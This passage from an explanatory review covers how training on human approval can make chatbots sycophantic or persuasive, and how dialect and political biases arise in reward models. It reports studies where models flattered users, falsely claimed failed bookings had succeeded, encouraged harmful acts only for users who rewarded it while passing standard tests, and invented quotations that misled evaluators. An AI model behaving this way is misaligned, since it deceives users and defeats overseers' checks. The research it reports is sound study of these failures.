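Even if people don't want flattery, training on their approval could produce it because annotators may mostly compare answers in the ordinary range, where slightly more supportive answers do win. A reward model could learn that more support is better and apply this to gushing answers that the annotators never saw. Neither study tested this explanation. Users also approved of the new GPT-4o in a brief test, and annotators likewise judge answers one at a time, before repeated praise becomes irritating.

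Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest a cause that requires no bias. They had an AI model grade how much each answer in three preference datasets agreed with the claims in the user's message. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user than the other answer did, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
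|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Users are usually right, and when they are, annotators who prefer agreement are choosing the better answer. But a reward model that can't always distinguish true claims from false ones may learn a simpler rule, that answers agreeing with the user are better. It would then reward agreement with false claims, even though no annotator had done so.

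This can't be the whole explanation for Arena, where the preference for agreement was strongest on invalid claims about morals and relationships. The preference was also about twice as strong when the stakes for the user were high as when they were low (16.3 against 7.8 points), while in HH-RLHF it nearly disappeared at high stakes. Across the datasets, annotators favoured validation more when the user sounded defensive or seemed to want reassurance, which fits the idea of saving face. However, these comparisons don't control for other qualities of the answers, so some of the agreeable answers may have won because they were clearer or more detailed.

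### Does it matter who wrote the prompt?

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that chatbots become more sycophantic if the people who write the prompts also rate the replies, because they are more likely to share the prompts' mistaken beliefs and so reward agreement. Someone who believes that muscle turns into fat and asks a chatbot about it would still believe it when rating the replies, whereas some strangers rating the same replies would know better.

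The conjecture seems to be untested. A direct test would show the same pairs of answers to the people who wrote the prompts and to other annotators, and compare how often each group chose the more agreeable answer. The three datasets in the table don't allow this comparison, because HH-RLHF's workers, Arena's visitors and Community Alignment's annotators all judged answers in conversations they had started. Even so, the overall lean ranges from 1.5 to 10.6 points. The datasets also differ in their instructions, topics and how much the answers in a pair differ. In Community Alignment, the two answers were equally agreeable in 70% of pairs, so only the other 30% could show a preference for agreement.

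Two other pieces of evidence bear loosely on this conjecture. The GPT-4o episode fits it, since the thumbs ratings in ChatGPT come from the users who asked the questions. But Sharma and colleagues' crowd workers sometimes preferred the sycophantic reply even though they had not written the prompts about misconceptions. The effect can therefore occur when raters did not write the prompt, though writing it could still strengthen the effect.

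Even a clear positive result would not show why prompt writers prefer agreement. They may believe the mistake in their prompt, or they may be embarrassed by a correction. To test these explanations, researchers could tell some of the writers the right answer before they rate the replies. If the preference for agreement then disappeared, it came from the mistaken belief, but if it persisted, a wish for support or to save face would be the better explanation.

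### Sycophancy without a preference for agreement

Annotators who reward only warmth might also make a chatbot sycophantic. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested the effect of training for warmth alone. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations to be warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten answers through supervised fine-tuning, without preference labels or a reward model.

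The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals' on questions about general facts, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. The difference grew to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and to 12.1 when the message also contained an emotional cue. The researchers illustrate this with a user who feels down and thinks the Earth is flat, and a warm model that sympathizes and agrees.

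Several checks suggest that warmth caused the drop in accuracy. When three of the models were fine-tuned on cold, concise versions of the same answers, they stayed about as accurate as the originals or became more accurate. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on one test. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but a difference of 7 points remained after adjusting for length.

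The meaning of "warmth" is less clear. For the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), researchers instructed GPT-4o to rewrite answers, keeping every factual detail while validating the user's feelings and offering reassurance. Models trained on these examples of validating feelings may have learned to validate users' factual claims too. The researchers compared 50 rewritten answers with the originals, so they could have missed small losses of candour in the rest.

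Annotators could therefore choose the warm reply to the panicking speaker for its kindness and, without meaning to, train the chatbot to agree with false claims. Ibrahim and colleagues did not train on such choices, so this effect is an inference. They suggest two reasons why warmth and agreement might be linked. People often soften the truth to protect a relationship, so a model could learn the link from human conversations in its pretraining text. Or earlier preference learning could have created it, since their developers had already tuned all five models.

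Claude 2 was also sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began. Sharma and colleagues conclude that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contribute, although this observation can't separate their effects. They add that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it out, but the one used for Claude 2 did not. Preference learning can therefore be responsible for preserving sycophancy that began earlier in training.

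AI judges can add to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for 20 values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Small Llama models, each trained with one of the 20 rubrics, agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for models trained with rubrics that favoured the opposite values. The difference is modest, and the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, inappropriate agreement rose for some and fell for others.

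### How sycophantic are chatbots in 2026?

Sycophancy varies widely among current models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models about 3,300 messages written to invite unwarranted agreement, and the rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) tested how often 17 models reversed their stance, and the rates ranged from 5.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7% for the small open model Mistral-7B. More capable models were less sycophantic in that test, whereas studies from 2022 found that larger models repeated users' views more often. Developers now test for sycophancy, which may explain part of the change.

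No single ranking holds across tests, however. Huang and Zhang gave eleven models short moral dilemmas and then pushed back in different ways. They compared how often a model changed its verdict after pushback with how often it did so when simply asked again. Two kinds of pushback gave very different results.

| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
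| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 points | +4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

Across ten of the models, the correlation between the two rankings was about zero. Claude Opus 5 barely moved under either. For most of the others, the effect of a stated opinion was about 40 points larger on dilemmas where the model's own verdict varied between attempts.

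Anthropic reported in June 2026 that sycophancy had fallen markedly from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5. The table supports this for mild disputes but contradicts it for stated opinions. Anthropic also found slightly more "wet blanket" answers, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising, so training a chatbot to agree less can evidently make it too negative.

Sycophancy depends on instructions and context as well as training. When users repeatedly challenged GPT-5.4-mini's answers in Naveed and Fain's tests, its accuracy was 59.6% by default, 81.9% with instructions to put accuracy first and 8.7% with strongly sycophantic instructions. Klem and Peters tested four chatbots on posts from a Reddit forum where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, comparing the consumer apps with the programming interfaces that researchers normally use. The apps were generally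 more sycophantic, so most published tests may understate the sycophancy the public encounters. DeepSeek was an exception, telling both sides of a conflict that they were not at fault in 82.3% of cases through the programming interface but in 43% through its app.

Personalisation can also increase sycophancy. OpenAI noticed in 2025 that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes did this, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before each message, and inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. The users were invented and their profiles unusually tidy, so the increase is probably smaller in real conversations.

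## Do the learned styles change what people believe and do?

People may enjoy a chatbot's agreement or confidence without trusting the chatbot more, and they may trust it without changing their minds. A preference label records only which answer somebody judged better. Researchers therefore have to measure trust, beliefs and behavior separately to find out whether a learned style affects them.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

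In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first compared 11 chatbots with human advisers on 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered on Reddit or in advice columns. An AI judge marked each reply as explicitly approving of what the user had done or planned to do, explicitly disapproving, or neither.

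The researchers write that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". In Fortune, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) repeated the percentage in the headline *Sycophantic AI tells users they're right 49% more than humans do*, while the technology site The Decoder correctly gave the gap in percentage points. Among replies that took a side, humans approved 39% of the time and the chatbots 87% on average, a gap of 48 points. The chatbots therefore approved more than twice as often as humans. The usual wording understates this difference, since a rate 49% above the human one would be only 58%.

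The 49 appears to be the average of this 48 and two figures that are weaker evidence, 51 and 47. The chatbots sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had found at fault, so the human rate was zero by design. The 47 is the chatbots' approval rate for statements about harmful actions, such as pretending to have posted some documents, and there is no human rate to compare it with.

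These rates also exclude most of the replies, which neither approved nor disapproved explicitly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the counts in their preprint of the same title. The table gives shares of all replies to the advice requests, except in the last column.

| Adviser | Approved | Disapproved | Neither | Approval rate when taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 12% | 19% | 68% | 39% |
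| GPT-5 | 39% | 4% | 57% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18% | 5% | 77% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B | 11% | 3% | 86% | 77% |

GPT-5 approved far more often than people did, but Mistral-7B approved slightly less often. All 11 chatbots rarely told anyone they were wrong, and none disapproved in more than about 7% of its replies. The human advice may be harsher than average, since it came from columnists and the Reddit comments with the most votes. All the models date from 2024 and 2025.

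### What one-sided advice does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined being a Reddit poster whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. One poster had told his family at Christmas that his wife was six weeks pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Participants read a reply that either cleared or faulted the poster. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions as justified in one version and unjustified in the other, and to be polite in both.

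Participants then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. The table shows how the approving version shifted the average ratings compared with the disapproving one.

| Experiment | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, stated source varied | +1.53 | −1.03 |
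| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when participants discussed their own lives, which they knew more about and had presumably already formed a view on. In the imagined conflicts, participants also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read an approving reply, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a disapproving one. This is the closest the experiments came to measuring behaviour, but the recipient was imaginary, and nobody checked whether participants in the live chats later apologised to anyone.

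Participants also preferred the approving version. They rated its quality 9 to 15% higher, and in the live chats they trusted its competence 8% more and its morality 9% more. They were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions.

The main difficulty in interpreting all these results is the lack of a neutral adviser. One version took the user's side and the other opposed it, so the experiments can't show how much of the difference comes from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them doubt. The researchers say that participants often read neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral condition hard to construct. Likewise, the preference for approving advice in the ratings may be largely a dislike of criticism, which would fit Naveed and Fain's finding that sycophantic versions of a chatbot pleased people no more than the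 ordinary one.

The live chats are still relevant to ordinary chatbots. When Cheng and colleagues gave the same conversations to the standard GPT-4o and GPT-5, both approved of the user's actions about as often as the approving version did. A user who took a quarrel to a chatbot of that generation would therefore have received similar approval, and would have come away surer of being right than after talking to a critical chatbot.

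In the first experiment, half the replies had a neutral, machine-like tone, and GPT-4o had rewritten the other half to sound like a close friend, with openings such as "Hey there". The friendly tone had no significant effect on how far participants thought they were right or on their willingness to repair the relationship, though the true effect could still be as large as nearly half a point on the seven-point scale. Chatbots often combine a warm style with a verdict in the user's favour, but in this experiment the verdict had a far larger effect than the style.

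In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a reply came from another person and others that the same reply came from an AI. Participants trusted the supposed human more and rated the reply more highly. But approval shifted both groups' judgments to a similar degree, so people who distrust AI advice can still be moved by it. Approval did have a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as objective, but this is only a correlation because the researchers did not assign participants to see it that way.

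Exploratory analysis suggests how approval might influence people. In the live chats, the approving version invited users to consider the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, and the disapproving version did so much more often. Participants described the two versions as objective or unbiased at similar rates, 7% and 8%. Few seem to have noticed that the adviser had taken a side before they told their story.

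### Persuasion on political questions

Approval strengthens a view the user already holds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied a different task, persuading people to accept a view they reject. They ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. They instructed each model to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

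The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the last experiment, a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 moved political opinions by 8.6 points, and a version from March 2025 moved them by 11.8. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by GPT-4o. When the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment a month later, between 36 and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

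The researchers next tested whether training could make a model more persuasive. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the participant's opinion. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect, a method called best-of-N sampling. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of two open Llama models. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, matching the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their replies varied less, so selecting among them made less difference.

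This shows what training for persuasion can do, but not what training on ordinary preference labels does. Those labels don't record whether an answer changed the annotator's mind. Rewarding persuasion could favour different answers from rewarding preference, since people may dislike an argument that persuades them or enjoy one that doesn't.

Supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations did not make the models more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Instructions on how to argue mattered more. Models told simply to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 points on average, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Techniques from psychology, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction.

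The most persuasive strategies also produced the most checkable claims per conversation. Each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion, and differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the number of claims, so something else that changed with the instructions could explain part of this association. If claims are the cause, the models persuaded people more by supplying what looked like evidence than through tone.

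Much of that evidence was unreliable. The researchers rated the claims using an AI system with web search, and checked its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. They rated 81% of all claims as more accurate than not, but the share was lower in the most persuasive conditions. When GPT-4o's March 2025 version was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The persuasion reward model made the Llama models' claims about two percentage points less accurate. For the combination of the most persuasive model, instructions and training, the researchers estimated a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, with 30% of claims inaccurate.

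The falsehoods don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, its claims became less accurate, but it was no more persuasive than when told to use facts. Across the conditions, the number of false claims also made no difference once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The inaccuracy looks like a by-product of making so many claims so quickly.

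This suggests one way that ordinary preference labels might make a chatbot more persuasive without anyone intending it. Annotators favour longer and more informative answers and miss many factual errors, so preference learning could increase the number of claims in an answer faster than it increases their accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this, but their comparison of the two GPT-4o versions makes it worth testing. The versions were about the same size, but OpenAI trained them differently after pretraining. In a direct comparison, the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. The researchers estimate that even a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute would increase persuasiveness by slightly less, 3.2 points.

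Something in OpenAI's later training therefore had a large effect on persuasion. It may have been preference learning, but OpenAI has not disclosed what changed. The newer version came out a month before the sycophantic update of April 2025, so the thumbs-up signal added in that update can't have caused the effect.

Newer systems compare well even with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. Like the earlier experiments, it tests deliberate persuasion, which users don't normally ask of a chatbot.

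### Training on users' approval

Users' ratings could reward influence more directly than paid workers' labels, because a user's rating may depend on what the chatbot has just led that user to believe. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. A small Llama model repeatedly talked to the simulated users and trained on their ratings. The training method, a relative of DPO, suits thumbs-up data because it learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs.

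In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for a user, but its booking tool failed with an error the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the failure. After training, it often claimed that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again, and rated encouragement highly. The model had already been through safety training and gave sensible advice at first, but within a few rounds of training on these ratings it was encouraging them.

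The researchers then had most of the therapy users reward honest advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while behaving well with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were the same as before training, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the problem.

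Two remedies had mixed results. Adding human preference data about safety did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data reduced the lies about bookings. But the chatbot then learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

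The experiment used only simulated users, which the researchers designed to reward bad behaviour. The researchers concede that one of their other settings was unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows that a training method can find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how common they are or whether a real person would act on the advice.

Training on paid workers' labels leaves less room for this kind of targeting. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the worker who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tactics that work on most workers. The exception is when workers judge conversations they took part in, as Anthropic's crowd workers did.

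In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations between real users and Claude. Two of the four authors are at Anthropic. They looked for signs that a user might come away with false beliefs, hand moral judgments to the chatbot, or let it make personal decisions that didn't fit the user's own values, which they call disempowerment potential. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' elaborate theories that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In others, it wrote the full text of a user's messages to a romantic partner.

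The most common severe risk, that of users forming false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though milder cases were much more common in discussions of relationships and lifestyle. The classifiers found direct signs that users had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and that they had acted against their own values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because the researchers could see harm only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation.

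The researchers also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds of risk and in all subject areas. Ratings were also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values. In those conversations, users often expressed regret, such as by saying "it wasn't me" about a message that Claude had drafted.

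The contrast suggests that users can mark a conversation down for a harm they have noticed, but have no reason to mark it down for a falsehood they still believe. A chatbot trained on such ratings could learn to avoid advice that users immediately regret and still learn to confirm their mistaken beliefs. The evidence is indirect, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who click a rating may also differ from those who don't.

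### Do ordinary labels make a chatbot more convincing?

The most direct evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which compared two small models before and after RLHF. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs. The researchers hired 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering and 10 students with programming experience to judge whether the output was correct, and paid bonuses for correct judgments. Readers had three minutes per question and programmers had ten.

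For the reading task, the researchers trained the model with two rewards, one from a reward model trained on ordinary Arena votes and the other from a reward model trained on people's judgments of arguments about similar passages. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available, to imitate the few simple tests that human evaluators usually write. This reward used no preference labels.

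| Training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

RLHF barely increased the share of correct outputs in any of the three cases, but evaluators approved more outputs after it. When the reward came from judgments of arguments, evaluators did worse than chance. Carelessness doesn't explain the change, because the readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. Reinforcement learning itself doesn't explain it either, because models rewarded for actual correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often.

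The evaluators' comments indicate that before RLHF, the reading model often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence when it was wrong. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more plausible. In a wrong answer about the cost of open-access publishing, it made up a quotation full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones could pass all the tests evaluators wrote for them.

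The result with Arena votes links ordinary preference labels to a persuasive style that changed people's beliefs. Visitors to Arena did not intend to reward deception, and the researchers did not tell the model to mislead anyone. But the setting made people easy to mislead. The passages ran to about 5,000 words and word fragments, far more than anyone could read carefully in three minutes, so evaluators had to rely on the model's argument. The reading model was a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, very weak by the standards of 2026, and it learned to argue for answers it often couldn't work out. A more capable model could earn approval more often by being right. The evaluators also had no prior opinion about the passages, and people are easier to mislead about an unfamiliar text than about politics or their own families.

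Later research from Anthropic found a milder result with a much larger reward model. Sharma, McCain and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and kept the reply that scored highest with a standard reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. This barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The reward model did not favour such replies as strongly as users' thumbs-up ratings might suggest, but it did not discourage them either. The prompts were artificial, and the AI grader sometimes judged nearly identical replies differently. The test also did not measure how the replies affected people.

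One experiment, with a small model and hurried readers, therefore provides some evidence that ordinary labels can make a model better at convincing people of wrong answers. None of these studies shows that such labels give a chatbot more influence over users' political opinions or personal decisions. The political experiments rewarded persuasion directly, the experiments on advice used instructions instead of training, and the ratings that produced manipulation came from simulated users.

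A direct test would train two chatbots from the same reference model, one on ordinary preference labels and one on the same labels corrected for a bias that annotators share, such as a preference for agreement or confident claims. People would then discuss a real decision with one of the chatbots, and neither chatbot would be instructed to persuade them. The researchers would ask people how much they liked and trusted the chatbot, compare their beliefs before and after the conversation, and contact them weeks later to find out what they had done.

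## Do social biases pass through the labels too?

Annotators might also rate an answer higher or lower because of its dialect, its politics or what it suggests about the writer's race, gender or nationality. No test with real people seems to have traced such a bias from the labels into a chatbot. Ferrara and colleagues know of no public preference dataset that both identifies its annotators and contains answers with a marker of gender or race, so they inserted names and simulated the votes.

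Ordinary labels reveal little about annotators' social biases. Chatbots rarely sign their answers and almost always write standard English, so annotators seldom choose between two answers that differ in a social marker such as a name or dialect. Most researchers have therefore looked for bias in finished reward models and chatbots, then tried to trace its source, which need not be the annotators.

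### Dialect in reward models

The most detailed tests concern African American English, which has its own rules of grammar and pronunciation. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 public reward models on 1,843 prompts from a standard test set, each with a better and a worse answer. They used a rule-based program to convert the prompts and answers into African American English, and assumed that this did not change which answer was better.

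All 17 models picked the better answer less often after the conversion, by an average of four percentage points. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one example, a user asks for their partner's iPhone PIN. When the question was in standard English, one reward model scored a refusal higher than a reply that gave out a number. When the question was changed to "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the same model scored the reply with the number higher.

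Every model also scored the standard version of the answers higher on average, with moderate to large effects (0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations). But this pattern did not hold for 2,365 texts that people had written, mostly tweets, each paired with a version in standard English. Six models favoured the standard version, nine favoured the African American one, and two showed no clear difference.

The converted text may have scored badly because it was odd. In an earlier check, speakers of the dialect rated the respelling rules only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness, though they thought the rules preserved the meaning well. The tweets are a poor test too, because they aren't answers to prompts and the researchers had to score them without one. So it is unclear from these two results whether the reward models penalise the dialect as people really write it.

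It is also unclear what the labels contributed to the drop in accuracy. Mire and colleagues found that African American English is rare in preference datasets, and a shortage of examples could explain the drop even if no annotator disliked the dialect. The nearest evidence about human judgments is earlier research they cite on a different task, labeling toxic language. It found racial bias in the labels, with tweets in African American English more likely to be marked offensive.

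*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) tested ten reward models by giving them the same problem in standard English and in African American English, followed by the same correct answer. Eight models gave significantly different scores for the two versions. On average, scores were higher with standard English for problems about algorithms, but higher with African American English for logic and planning. The effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation. These results are hard to explain by a general bias against African American English, although the test changed only the question, while Mire and colleagues also changed the answers.

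AI judges could add a dialect bias of their own. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which models judged people's traits from their tweets. The models were biased against tweets in African American English, and more so when they compared two tweets directly. Preference labels from AI judges also usually come from direct comparisons, so the format might enlarge a small bias. But judging a writer's character differs from judging an answer.

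### Dialect in finished chatbots

An early study of ChatGPT found that users of some varieties of English got worse replies. Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (*Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, 2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 letters, posts and messages in ten varieties, and had native speakers rate the replies. GPT-3.5's replies to the eight varieties other than standard American and British English scored 25% worse for demeaning content, 19% worse for stereotyping, 15% worse for condescension and 9% worse for comprehension than its replies to those two. However, its replies to African American English scored no worse for stereotyping than its replies to the standard varieties.

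GPT-3.5 also mostly answered in standard English. When it replied to messages in American English, its replies had 78% as many of that variety's distinctive features as the messages did. The share was 16% for Indian English, 3% for African American English and 2% for Jamaican English. Among the eight varieties, it was higher for those with more potential speakers, which suggests that the amount of training text matters.

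Chatbots aren't necessarily wrong to answer in standard English. When Fleisig and colleagues told the models to imitate the user's style, stereotyping got worse, and it was worse in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5. One speaker of African American English was "somewhat disturbed" by the idea of chatbots reproducing the dialect. Mire and colleagues cite another study in which speakers of the dialect found a chatbot less trustworthy if it used the dialect than if it used standard English.

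In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) tested open models at successive stages of training to find out when such gaps appear. The models read transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word for the other to guess, and had to name the word. The pretrained Mistral model got about 8% right whether the players were American, Indian or Nigerian. Supervised fine-tuning raised its accuracy by different amounts for the three groups, shown here in percentage points.

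| Fine-tuned version of Mistral | Indian English | Nigerian English | American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +15.2 | +20.3 | +29.3 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | +20.3 | +27.9 | +36.3 |

Fine-tuning improved results for all three varieties of English, but the gap between them grew from about one point to as much as 17. Preference learning afterwards had much less effect. It significantly improved results for American English in one model, and its effects in the other were too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the dialect gap therefore arose before any preference labels were used. The labels for both models came from GPT-4, so human labels had no direct part in the gap.

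Gaps persist in more recent models. Elle found that models from four families, including GPT-5.5, reasoned less accurately when a problem was written in African American English. In tests of smaller open models, the dialect lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, while typing errors and translation into other languages lowered it by at most 1.2.

Part of the difficulty begins in pretraining. Elle measured how well nine pretrained models predicted the same problems in each dialect. On average, the models gave each word fragment about 1.75 times less probability when the problems were in African American English. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major pretraining datasets, partly because filters remove it disproportionately. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six models gave higher probability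 to a standard continuation even when the preceding text was in the dialect. In a multiple-choice version of the test, though, Gemma-3 chose the African American English continuation 63% of the time.

Human feedback may hide a bias without removing it. *Dialect vs Demographics* summarises earlier experiments in which models described African Americans favourably when the prompt named their race, but judged people harshly when only their dialect implied it. The contrast was sharper in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One possible reason is that annotators readily notice an insult to a named group but don't see racism in a harsh judgment of one writer. Newer results don't all fit this pattern, since naming the dialect made the models' judgments harsher in the side-by-side tests.

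### Changing only the country

Changing one word in an answer is a cleaner way to test for identity bias. Ryan and colleagues tested the Starling reward model, which had learned from GPT-4's preferences, by having it score the reply "I am from [country]" for each country. English-speaking Western countries tended to get higher scores than countries in the Middle East and Africa.

They then took 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and filled in each of 181 countries as the answer. On average across the questions, the reward model ranked only Morocco above the United States. For the countries that also appear in Gallup's polls of Americans, the model's ranking correlated with the public's at 0.93 for the 2017 poll and 0.85 for the 2023 poll.

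The chatbot trained with this reward model did not learn the same ranking. Its ranking, calculated from the probability it assigned to each answer, stayed close to those of other models built on Mistral. Ryan and colleagues suggest that questions of this kind rarely came up during training, so the reward model's bias about countries had little chance to affect the chatbot. A biased reward model is therefore a reason to suspect bias in the chatbot, but the chatbot has to be tested too.

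### Political opinions

Early evidence that feedback training shifts a model's politics came from opinion polls. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared models' answers to survey questions with those of American demographic groups. The mismatch was about as large as the divide between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Some models tuned with human feedback leaned left, and the models poorly reflected the views of some groups, including people over 65 and widowed people. Stanford HAI (2023), in a policy brief of the same title on this research, adds that feedback-tuned models were less representative than others.

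Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* lists hired annotators' judgments among the possible explanations for such bias. But Ryan and colleagues found similar shifts in Llama 2's chat version, which had learned from human labels, and in three chat models that had learned from GPT-4's labels. They compared models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. Before tuning, Llama 2 agreed with Nigerians 2.5 percentage points more than with Americans. After tuning, it agreed with Americans 3.5 points more than with Nigerians. Its answers also moved towards American views relative to those of Jordan and China, but hardly at all relative to those of Germany or Australia.

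A reward model can acquire a political lean even from labels about facts. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, matched by topic and similar in style. Three public reward models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The researchers then trained new reward models only to score true statements above false ones, using collections of scientific facts, encyclopedia claims, common misconceptions and everyday knowledge. They removed the little political content they found. The new models still leaned left in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

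Fulay and colleagues checked whether the true statements shared wording with the left-leaning ones. Shared wording could explain the result for the everyday facts, which language models had written, but not for the other three collections, and the researchers leave the cause open. The left lean also varied by topic: it was strongest on climate, energy and labour unions, while right-leaning statements scored higher on taxes. Some left-leaning statements on climate may have scored higher because they fit the science better, so part of the gap may not be bias.

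Given these results, a left-leaning reward model is weaker evidence that its annotators lean left, though annotators' politics may still matter. Every model in these political tests dates from 2023 or earlier, so the tests can't show which way chatbots lean in late 2026.

### Values inherited from the pretrained model

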